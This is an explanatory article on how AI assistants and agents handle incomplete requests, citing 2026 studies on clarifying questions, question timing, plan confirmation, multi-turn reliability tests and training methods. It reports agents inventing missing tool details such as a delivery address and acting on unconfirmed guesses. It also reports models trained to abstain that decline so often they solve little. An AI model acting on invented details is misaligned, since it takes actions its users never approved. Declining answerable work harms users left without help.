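In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on a wider range of work. They removed one or two details from each task and gave the agent a tool for questioning a simulated user. The table shows results for 100 tasks that involve operating other software. A task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

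| Model | Attempts with a question | Solved without asking | Solved with the option to ask | Solved with complete instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 47% | 78% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 42% | 74% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 39% | 71% | 87% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 44% | 65% | 93% |

(The two scores of 100% are there by design, since the researchers kept only tasks that these models could solve.)

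GPT-5.2 asked too often. In 20 of the 100 tasks, agents in earlier trials had reliably worked out the missing detail for themselves, so at least 85% of GPT-5.2's attempts at those tasks must have included an unnecessary question. But it also benefited most on code repairs, where the option to ask raised its success rate from 69% to 91%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in only 11% of its attempts at those repairs, and its success rate stayed at 79%.

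Pu and colleagues found that vague wording such as "the file" could be harder for agents to handle than a complete omission, because agents often guessed confidently instead of noticing the gap.

The most recent of these experiments, *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), covers whole projects. Its 100 tasks are based on freelance jobs for which clients had paid at least $4,000 each. An agent received an incomplete request, could question a simulated client without limit, and then built the software without further help. GPT-6 Astra did best, passing every test on 67 of the 100 tasks. The researchers also ran two cheaper models under three conditions to measure the effect of the questions.

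| Model | No questions | Questions first | Complete requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Asking questions closed 62% of the gap between having no information and having complete information for Luna, and 52% for GLM. Much of the remaining gap was probably due to information the agents never requested. In typical conversations, the nine models stopped asking when the client had fully explained only 34 to 54% of the hidden requirements. Agents may get less from real clients, because the simulated client was always available and a second model checked its replies, but a real client might also volunteer details.

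### Early questions work better

Li, Wang and colleagues also gave the two models more opportunities to ask questions by allowing them throughout development. Luna's success rate fell from 49% to 26% and GLM's from 39% to 13%. The researchers suggest that the agents confused outdated assumptions with current requirements as answers and code changes piled up. *SWE-INTERACT* (2026) reports a similar problem in a benchmark where a simulated user reveals requirements gradually and comments on the work, which roughly halves the success rates of the strongest models. Agents often learned what the user wanted but later forgot it or broke code that had worked.

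In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of timing by supplying a missing detail after a set share of the actions a task normally takes, rather than waiting for agents to ask. The table shows how many tasks agents solved in at least one of three attempts when the missing detail was the goal or the source of the data.

| When the detail arrived | Goal | Data source |
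|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 57% |
| After 10% of the work | 78% | 46% |
| After 30% | 50% | 36% |
| After 50% | 44% | 36% |
| After 70% | 39% | 32% |
| After 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

An agent that misunderstands the goal can waste nearly all its work, but one that lacks the right data can sometimes find it by exploring. A late answer about the goal made almost no difference, and on code repairs, agents that learned of a missing rule after 90% of the work still did better than those that never learned of it (68% against 56%). The claim in the paper's abstract that any answer after the midpoint is worse than none is therefore too strong. Some of the groups were also very small.

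In 300 sessions of simulated office work, the agents decided for themselves when to ask questions, and they asked late or not at all. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23% of its sessions, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

The Claude Sonnet models tended to explore before asking questions, which is compatible with these findings. Reading files changes nothing, so an agent can read them first, as long as it asks its important questions before making changes.

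### Users who want an answer now

Liu and colleagues object that users typically expect an immediate, provisional answer and that repeated questions conflict with people's idea of helpfulness. Pu and colleagues add that each question interrupts the user, delays the work and may reduce trust. Both concerns are plausible, but neither team measured them. People often ask each other such questions. Laban and colleagues cite a study of conversation logs in which humans were 15 times more likely than models to ask follow-up questions, but this doesn't show how many questions users will accept from a chatbot.

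An assistant can annoy users less by asking only when the answer would change the result. In an example from *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026), a user asks for the amount of an operating loss carryforward, and the table lists figures for both 2018 and 2019. The correct figure depends on the year, so it is worth asking which year the user means. If the two figures were identical, the question would waste the user's time.

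Recent models can follow an instruction to ask questions selectively. Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 either that the user was sitting beside it waiting to answer questions, or that the user was a busy executive whom it should interrupt only to prevent a factual failure. The second instruction cut the number of questions over 300 attempts from 266 to 124, but kept about two thirds of the improvement that the questions had brought. This change in behaviour is much larger than the study's hint would suggest, although the model and tasks were different.

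An assistant can also answer straight away and state what it assumed, for example, "In 2019 it was $4.2 million. I've assumed you want the latest year." If there are only two possibilities, it could give both figures. Users can easily correct a stated assumption, but a user who says nothing may not have read it, so the assistant should treat the assumption as unconfirmed until the user accepts it.

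For a request that depends on taste, a short draft may be more useful than a question. Someone who can't say how formal a speech should be can often decide after reading two sentences of it. The draft should be short and marked as provisional, because it stays in the context and the model may rely too heavily on it later. The experiments above compared asking with guessing, so they don't show whether stated assumptions or short drafts would have worked as well as questions.

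### What a question costs and what a wrong guess costs

Whether to ask depends on three quantities: the cost of asking ($c$), the probability that a guess is wrong ($p$) and the cost of a wrong guess ($L$). If the user's answer would settle the matter, the assistant should ask when

$$pL > c$$

Suppose a business owner wants to tell a customer called Alex about a price rise. An assistant that only drafts the email has to choose between a formal and a friendly tone. An agent that also sends it has to work out which Alex the owner means, because two customers have that name and they pay different prices. The figures below are invented.

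| | Draft: which tone? | Send: which Alex? |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of asking | 1 minute | 1 minute |
| Chance that the guess is wrong | 20% | 5% |
| Cost of a wrong guess | 2 minutes to change the tone | 300 minutes to apologise and sort out the prices |
| Expected cost of guessing | 0.4 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Chance of error at which asking pays off | above 50% | above 0.3% |

An assistant that is unsure what tone a message should have should go ahead and draft it. An agent that is unsure of the recipient should ask before sending the message, even though its guess about the recipient is more likely to be right than the assistant's guess about the tone.

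The calculation works only if the model can estimate how likely it is to be wrong. Many of the models in Vijayvargiya and colleagues' experiment couldn't distinguish a complete report from a vague one, so they are unlikely to distinguish a 0.1% risk from a 1% risk. The software should therefore always require confirmation for actions that are hard or impossible to reverse, rather than let the model decide whether to ask.

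### Guesses that become actions

A user can ignore a wrong guess in a chat, but an agent that acts on one can change a file, send a message or make a purchase, and starting a new chat won't undo any of these. *AgentAbstain* (2026) cites earlier tests in which agents tended to invent missing details for their tools instead of asking. If an agent invents a valid-looking delivery address, an ordering system will process it like a real one.

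Gulati and colleagues express the loss as a limit on what a late answer can be worth:

$$V(t) \le V(0)\,[1 - C(t)]$$

$V(0)$ is the value of the missing information at the start, $V(t)$ is its value at a later time $t$, and $C(t)$ is the share of the agent's actions so far that depended on that information. If 60% of the actions depended on a wrong guess, the information is worth at most 40% of its initial value. It can be worth less because the agent also has to undo or work around those actions.

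The formula assumes that the agent can't undo its actions, so builders can relax the limit by making actions reversible. An agent can save an email as a draft, edit a copy of a file or fill a shopping basket without paying. While it waits for a reply, it can also do work that doesn't depend on the missing detail. The user then has to answer before the final step but doesn't have to interrupt a meeting.

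### Confirming requirements and plans

An agent can check its understanding by showing the user what it intends to do before it acts. We have little direct evidence on how well this works, since the experiments above tested questions, not approval screens. Pu and colleagues compared four types of agent and found that the type that had to write an explicit plan asked the most questions, which suggests that planning exposes gaps. However, the simplest type completed the most tasks overall.

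The plan should be short enough to read and should separate what the user said from what the agent assumed. An interface could keep such a list visible beside the conversation. For a price rise that affects many customers, it might look like this:

| Current requirement | Where it came from | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The new price is £12 a month from 1 March | Your first message | Confirmed |
| Email every customer who pays monthly | Your third message | Confirmed |
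| Leave out customers who pay yearly | Assumed | Please decide |
| Sign the email "Accounts team" | Assumed | Change if you like |

The user can correct a line in the list directly. If the user explains the correction in another message instead, the model might apply it to only part of the work. If the list is also the agent's requirements file, the model receives the direct correction too. Li, Wang and colleagues recommend that agents update their record of requirements, their plan and their tests whenever an answer changes an assumption.

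Approving a plan shouldn't count as approving everything that follows. Just before an agent sends emails, it should show the user the final text and the number of recipients, and say that it can't recall the messages. If the text or the recipients change after that, it should ask again. Routine steps such as opening a file don't need approval, and a user who has to approve every one may stop reading the requests.

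Confirmation also can't guarantee that the agent will do what it agreed to do. In Li, Wang and colleagues' experiment, for 6 to 8% of all requirements, agents described the requirement correctly but wrote software that failed the tests for it. In one task, GPT-5.6 Luna correctly explained that the program should report an error if its historical data was malformed, but return an empty result if there was no history. However, the code it wrote turned one kind of malformed data into an empty list before checking it, so the program didn't report the error. Builders can catch such failures by turning each confirmed requirement into a test. Here, one test would supply an empty history and another malformed data, and the code would have to pass both before the agent could report the work as finished.

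## How developers can test and train for reliable conversations

A product team can repeat the Microsoft–Salesforce experiment on a small scale, with its own tasks, to measure how often an assistant gets lost when users explain a task over several messages. Testing each requirement can't measure this, because it only checks whether one piece of work is right.

### Building the test

The team needs about 100 requests that users originally sent in one message. Software must be able to check the results, for instance by comparing a query's output with a known answer. Each request should contain at least three requirements, and the later ones should change the whole solution. Many won't qualify. When Laban and colleagues split the 164 programming problems in HumanEval, they kept only 45 and discarded the rest as too simple. With suitable requests in hand, the team can proceed as follows:

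1. Have a language model divide each request into separate facts and turn each fact into a short message. The first message should state the goal, and the rest should make sense in any order.
2. Read the messages against the original request. Restore anything that is missing, and keep the user's wording where possible.
3. Run the original request, a list of all the messages and a shuffled version of the list ten times each. Repair or drop the task if either list scores less than 80% of what the original scores.
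4. Have another model play the user and send no more than one of the messages per turn, choosing whichever best fits the assistant's last reply.
5. Run every task ten times in FULL, CONCAT and SHARDED, using the product's own system prompt, tools and method of shortening the history.
6. Compare the averages, then compare how much the ten runs of each task differ.

Splitting a question into pieces can drop information in ways that are easy to overlook. In an example from the study's instructions for checking the pieces, the original question asks which Asian countries have more people than any country in Africa. The pieces mention Asian countries, their populations, a comparison of size and the African countries, but leave out that the Asian population has to be the larger one. An assistant that fails on these pieces hasn't got lost, because it never received the full question.

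Laban and colleagues averaged three hours of manual work per 100 instructions. Checking and editing each instruction took one to three minutes, far less time than writing the pieces from scratch. But they started from benchmarks that already had answers and scoring programs, so a team that has to write its own should allow more time.

Running 100 tasks ten times in each of three settings takes 3,000 conversations. At the study's average of about 2.5 cents per conversation, the test would cost about $75. Testing an agent that runs tools for an hour per task will cost far more, so its developers may have to start with fewer tasks.

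### Reading the results

Each comparison changes one part of the set-up.

| Comparison | What changes | What a large drop suggests |
|---|---|---|
| FULL to CONCAT | The wording | The split lost information, or the model is sensitive to phrasing |
| CONCAT to shuffled list | The order of the facts | Some of the pieces depend on each other |
| CONCAT to SHARDED | The facts arrive over several turns, with the model's replies in between | The model gets lost in conversation |
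| Best to worst runs of one task | Only chance, and the course the conversation takes | Users with the same request will get very different results |

Suppose an assistant averages 90 in FULL, 75 in CONCAT and 60 in SHARDED. Half of the 30-point loss already appears in CONCAT, which has only a single turn, so the team should check how it split the tasks before changing how the product handles conversation history.

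For most products, it makes sense to let every conversation run to the end and score the last answer. The study ended each conversation at the first correct answer, so it could not detect a model that found the right answer and then replaced it with a wrong one. Developers should also count the conversations in which the assistant never answers.

The unreliability score is so coarse on pass/fail tasks that developers learn more from counting how many tasks passed every time, failed every time or gave mixed results.

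Small differences between average scores mean little. *Found in Conversation* used 103 maths problems with ten runs each, and most of its averages still had 95% confidence intervals of about plus or minus 5 to 7 points. Much of that uncertainty comes from the choice of problems, so adding tasks helps more than adding runs. A team comparing two versions of its product should test both on the same tasks and compare their scores on each one.

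The simulated user and the scoring program make mistakes too. Laban and colleagues write that they inspected 200 conversations by hand, but the caption of their results table gives the number as 100.

| Part of the simulation | Correct |
|---|---|
| The user revealed exactly one piece, in full | 96.0% |
| The message fitted the conversation | 98.4% |
| The program recognised the type of reply | 95.2% |
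| The program extracted the answer properly | 97.0% |
| The conversation as a whole remained valid | 97.8% |

All the inspected conversations about databases and actions were valid, compared with 96% of those about code and maths. These rates apply only to one simulator on these four tasks. A team that builds its own simulator should read a sample of the conversations and treat a gap of two or three points as a possible fault in the test.

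### Testing what the simulation leaves out

The study's simulated user never took anything back, but Chen, Chen and colleagues describe how to test for changes of mind. They alter one requirement in each task and work out the correct answer to the altered version as well. The simulated user mentions the alteration shortly after stating the original requirement, then accepts or rejects the change in the next message.

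The two requirements must produce different answers, or developers can't tell from the score which one the assistant followed. One of the researchers' database tasks asks for the cities that more than one employee under 30 comes from, and the answer is Bath. If the age limit is 32, the answer is Bath and Bristol. An assistant that returns both cities after the user has rejected the higher limit has used the wrong limit. If the answer had been Bath under both limits, the researchers would have discarded the change.

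Two control versions help interpret the result. In one, the user asks two clarifying questions instead of proposing a change, which shows how much harm extra conversation does on its own. The other states the altered task directly in one message, to check whether that task is simply harder. In the researchers' test, the altered tasks were about as hard as the originals, with the eight models averaging 90.9% and 91.7% respectively. A team can also continue the conversation after the decision. When the researchers added four rounds of clarification at that point, accuracy fell by about another 3 points, although the task had not changed.

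Developers can also withhold a necessary fact and see whether the assistant notices. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL*, ended conversations before the user had revealed all the necessary information. In only about a third of cases, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised that they couldn't yet solve the task. An ordinary SHARDED score can hide this failure, because a model that guesses at every turn may still be right at the end.

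A team can also script simulated users who misread a term or give up, but it needs real conversations to find out how common these behaviors are.

### Why a lower temperature doesn't solve the problem

Developers can make a model's output less random by lowering its temperature. At the usual setting of 1, the model picks each token (a word or part of a word) at random, according to the probabilities it has calculated. At 0, it always picks the most likely token. If chance were the only problem, a temperature of 0 should make conversations reliable.

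Laban and colleagues varied the temperature of both the assistant and the model that played the user. They used 40 instructions, ten from each of the pass/fail tasks, with twenty runs per condition. The table shows unreliability, so lower numbers are better.

| Setting | GPT-4o at 1 | GPT-4o at 0 | GPT-4o-mini at 1 | GPT-4o-mini at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FULL | 17.8 | 2.8 | 16.0 | 6.8 |
| CONCAT | 20.2 | 5.8 | 20.2 | 9.5 |
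| SHARDED, user at 1 | 41.0 | 31.8 | 49.8 | 51.0 |
| SHARDED, user at 0 | 35.8 | 29.7 | 38.5 | 30.5 |

With complete instructions, GPT-4o became almost perfectly consistent. In conversation, its unreliability stayed near 30 even when both models were at 0.

The paper says that GPT-4o-mini's reliability in conversation didn't improve at any user temperature, but its table shows that unreliability fell by 8 points with the simulated user's temperature at 0 and rose by 9 points with it at 0.5. These changes could largely be chance, because in a sample of 40 instructions, unreliability rises by more than 2 points if a single pass/fail instruction fails three of its twenty runs rather than two.

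Some variation remains at a temperature of 0 because computers round numbers as they calculate, and the rounding can differ slightly from run to run. When two tokens are almost equally likely, that difference can change which one the model picks. The effect on a single reply is usually small, since two differently worded solutions can reach the same answer.

The difference between two runs can grow over a conversation. In one run of the snowball problem, the model might begin by asking how many snowballs Jay needs, while in another it might guess that he'll be ready in half an hour. The user answers the question with the target of 60, but may send a different fact in the second run. By the second turn, the two contexts contain different replies and may contain different user messages, and the second also contains a wrong answer that the model can build on. The runs can then end differently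 even if nothing after that point is random.

Longer conversations also give an assistant more chances to make mistakes. If it had a 10% chance at each turn of making a mistake it never recovered from, it would succeed in 90% of one-turn conversations but only 59% of five-turn ones.

Agents show a similar pattern. *PivotOPD* (He, Chang and colleagues, 2026) examined failed runs by three Qwen3 models and found that more than half contained an action, usually early in the run, that moved the agent further from finishing the task. These mistakes were often recoverable, and guiding the agent for only a few turns afterwards could be enough for it to succeed.

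A low temperature is still useful for tasks given in one complete message, such as extracting dates from invoices. But it only makes the answers more alike, so an assistant that misreads an instruction may misread it the same way every time.

### The targets for model builders

Laban and colleagues ask companies that train models to meet three targets together. A model should have similar aptitude in single-turn and multi-turn conversations, keep its multi-turn unreliability below 15, and do both at a temperature of 1.

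All fifteen models in the study were far from the second target, with unreliability between 44 and 63 in SHARDED. Only four were clearly below 15 even in FULL.

The first two targets are demanding only in combination, because neither aptitude nor unreliability alone reflects every failure. With ten pass/fail runs per task, a model's average score can't fall below its aptitude by more than its unreliability score. In conversation, a model that met both targets would therefore average within 15 points of its aptitude, which would be close to its single-turn aptitude.

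It is unclear whether any frontier lab reports this kind of comparison in its 2026 model documentation. The 2026 papers on training methods described below cite none. The sharded results for GPT-5.2, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 come from other research groups. A company choosing between models may therefore have to run the test itself.

### A model that teaches itself

*Found in Conversation* (May 2026) starts from the fact that a model which fails at a task when given it in pieces can often do it when given everything at once. Researchers at Stanford University trained five models for conversation using each model's own answers to single-message prompts. The models had 3 to 14 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, which makes them small by current standards.

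The first stage teaches the model to wait until it has all the facts before answering, using example conversations in which the assistant does so. The researchers built these conversations by splitting up maths problems that were not in the test. GPT-4o-mini wrote the replies that come before the answer in many styles, so that the model wouldn't memorise one phrase. Early replies say only that something is missing. Later ones may ask for a particular fact, but only after a check that the user hasn't given it yet and the problem requires it. The last reply is nearly always a correct answer that the same model had produced from the complete list of facts.

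Training on these examples raised Llama 3.1 8B's score in conversation from 44.7 to 55.6. But according to the researchers, models now tend to hold back too often.

In the second stage, the model acts as both teacher and student. The teacher is the original model, which sees all the facts in one list and writes an answer. The student is the model in training, which has been through a conversation and has its own earlier replies in its context. The software goes through the teacher's answer token by token and compares the probabilities that the two assign to each possible next token. It then adjusts the student to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's. Training minimises the average difference over the $n$ tokens of the answer:

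$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D_{JS}\left(p_i^{\text{teacher}} \,\|\, p_i^{\text{student}}\right)$$

$D_{JS}$, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. Suppose an answer to the snowball problem has reached "60 divided by". The teacher, which has the information about the melting, gives 12 a probability of 90% and 20 a probability of 10%. The student, which has already answered "3 hours", gives them 40% and 60%, so the divergence is 0.15. If training moves the student to 80% and 20%, the divergence falls to 0.01.

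The student model writes its own earlier replies during training, so it learns to reach the right answer from the kind of conversation it will produce in use. When Llama 3.1 8B was trained on ready-made replies instead, it scored 60.0, compared with 71.7 for the full method.

| Model | One message, before training | In pieces, before | In pieces, after | Share of single-message score reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
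| Llama 3.2 3B | 60.2 | 39.2 | 60.4 | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.5 | 44.7 | 71.7 | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.0 | 58.9 | 78.7 | 93% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 82.2 | 54.4 | 77.1 | 94% |
| Phi-4 14B | 89.4 | 61.2 | 82.4 | 92% |

The trained models were also more likely than the originals to attempt an answer once they had all the facts. Llama 3.1 8B failed to attempt one after the last piece of information in 22% of conversations before training and 3% after. Four of the five models used 17 to 33% fewer tokens because they no longer wrote long solutions based on guesses.

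The smallest model improved, but its score on complete lists fell by 7.6 points. The larger models lost at most 4.4. The paper reports averages but not unreliability, so it doesn't show whether any model met the target of 15.

The models also did much better on database queries and actions after some further training on each task. Phi-4, for example, rose from 38.5 to 82.2 on databases. But the models also learned the required answer format from the extra examples, and this would probably have raised their single-message scores too. On actions, two models scored higher with instructions given in pieces than they originally had with complete instructions, and the researchers attribute this to learning the format.

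The method assumes a cooperative user. In a check on 20 problems, the simulated user gave false values and corrected them later. The trained Llama 3.1 8B got 69.5% right, compared with 71.0% on the same problems without the false values. This is encouraging for handling corrections, but the check didn't include users who change their goal.

### Rewarding a model for holding back

Li and colleagues use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training strengthens the behaviour that earns a reward. The usual reward for a correct answer encourages the model to guess, because waiting is never rewarded.

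They therefore ended about a tenth of the training conversations before the user had supplied all the facts. They rewarded the model for writing "Abstain" instead of an answer in those conversations, and for solving the task in the rest. Training started with complete problems, then moved to problems split into two pieces, and added another piece each time the model's average reward reached 80% of its starting level. Without these gradual steps, the model improved much less.

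The headline result for Qwen3 8B is that its SHARDED score as a share of its CONCAT score, averaged over four tasks, rose from 62.6% to 75.1%. The average SHARDED score itself rose from 50.6 to 60.6. The model also recognised 73.4% of the unfinished tasks, up from 33.5%.

The balance between the two rewards matters a great deal, as a series of tests with the smaller Qwen3 1.7B shows.

| Share of training conversations with facts missing | SHARDED as a share of CONCAT | Unfinished tasks recognised |
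|---|---|---|
| Before training | 58.8% | 23.0% |
| None | 64.3% | 17.4% |
| 10% | 71.9% | 68.4% |
| 20% | 70.8% | 69.5% |
| 30% | 62.6% | 72.8% |
| 40% | 47.1% | 80.3% |
| 50% | 27.4% | 92.8% |

When the model was rewarded only for correct answers, it became slightly worse at noticing missing facts. When half of the conversations were unfinished, it declined to answer so often that it solved very little. A developer who looked only at the last column would have chosen the worst version.

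Both papers tested Qwen2.5 7B and got almost identical results on maths. Its SHARDED score rose from 58.9 to 78.7 with self-teaching and from 59.8 to 79.2 with rewards. On actions, the model scored 85.0 with self-teaching and 49.3 with rewards, but self-teaching had included extra examples from that task, whereas Li and colleagues trained on maths and code alone. It therefore seems worthwhile, with either method, to include some training on the kind of task the product will handle.

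Training a model to imitate another model worked poorly in both papers. When Li and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on conversations by Gemini 2.5 Pro, its SHARDED score as a percentage of its CONCAT score barely changed (62.6% to 62.7%). Llama 3.2 3B's score fell from 39.2 to 30.7 after it was trained to imitate the larger Llama 3.1 8B. The teacher models in these experiments also performed worse in multi-turn conversations than in single-turn ones.

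In *Breaking Contextual Inertia*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues combine the two ideas by giving the model one reward for a correct answer and another for a reply that the original model would have been likely to write if it had seen the whole task in one message. The second reward adds a training signal beyond whether the answer is correct, and steers the model away from its earlier replies.

### Training for changed requirements and early mistakes

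A model that has learned to combine every fact it is given may still be misled by a fact the user has withdrawn. Chen, Chen and colleagues adapt self-teaching to this problem by changing the teacher's input. If the user accepts a proposed change, the teacher receives the altered task in one message. If the user rejects it, the teacher receives the original task with no mention of the proposal. The student has to match the teacher's answer while working from the full conversation. The table compares the average accuracy of this method with that of ordinary training on example conversations, for four models of up to 26 billion parameters.

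| What happens in the conversation | Before training | Ordinary training | Self-teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| No interruption | 46.1 | 55.6 | 59.4 |
| Two clarifying questions | 42.7 | 51.8 | 55.6 |
| A change, accepted | 41.0 | 43.0 | 50.9 |
| A change, rejected | 31.5 | 39.1 | 38.6 |

Self-teaching was clearly better when the user accepted a change but had no advantage when the user rejected one. The average also obscures a drop in Qwen3 8B's maths score from 37.9 to 23.3 when the user rejected a change, although the model improved on maths in the other three kinds of conversation. After training its own model, a team should therefore rerun the change-of-mind tests as well as FULL and CONCAT.

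For agents, He and colleagues train on the turns where a run goes wrong. One part of their method steers the model towards the correct action at the point of the mistake. The other shows it how to recover afterwards. The model rarely recovers unaided, so it would seldom learn this from its own attempts.
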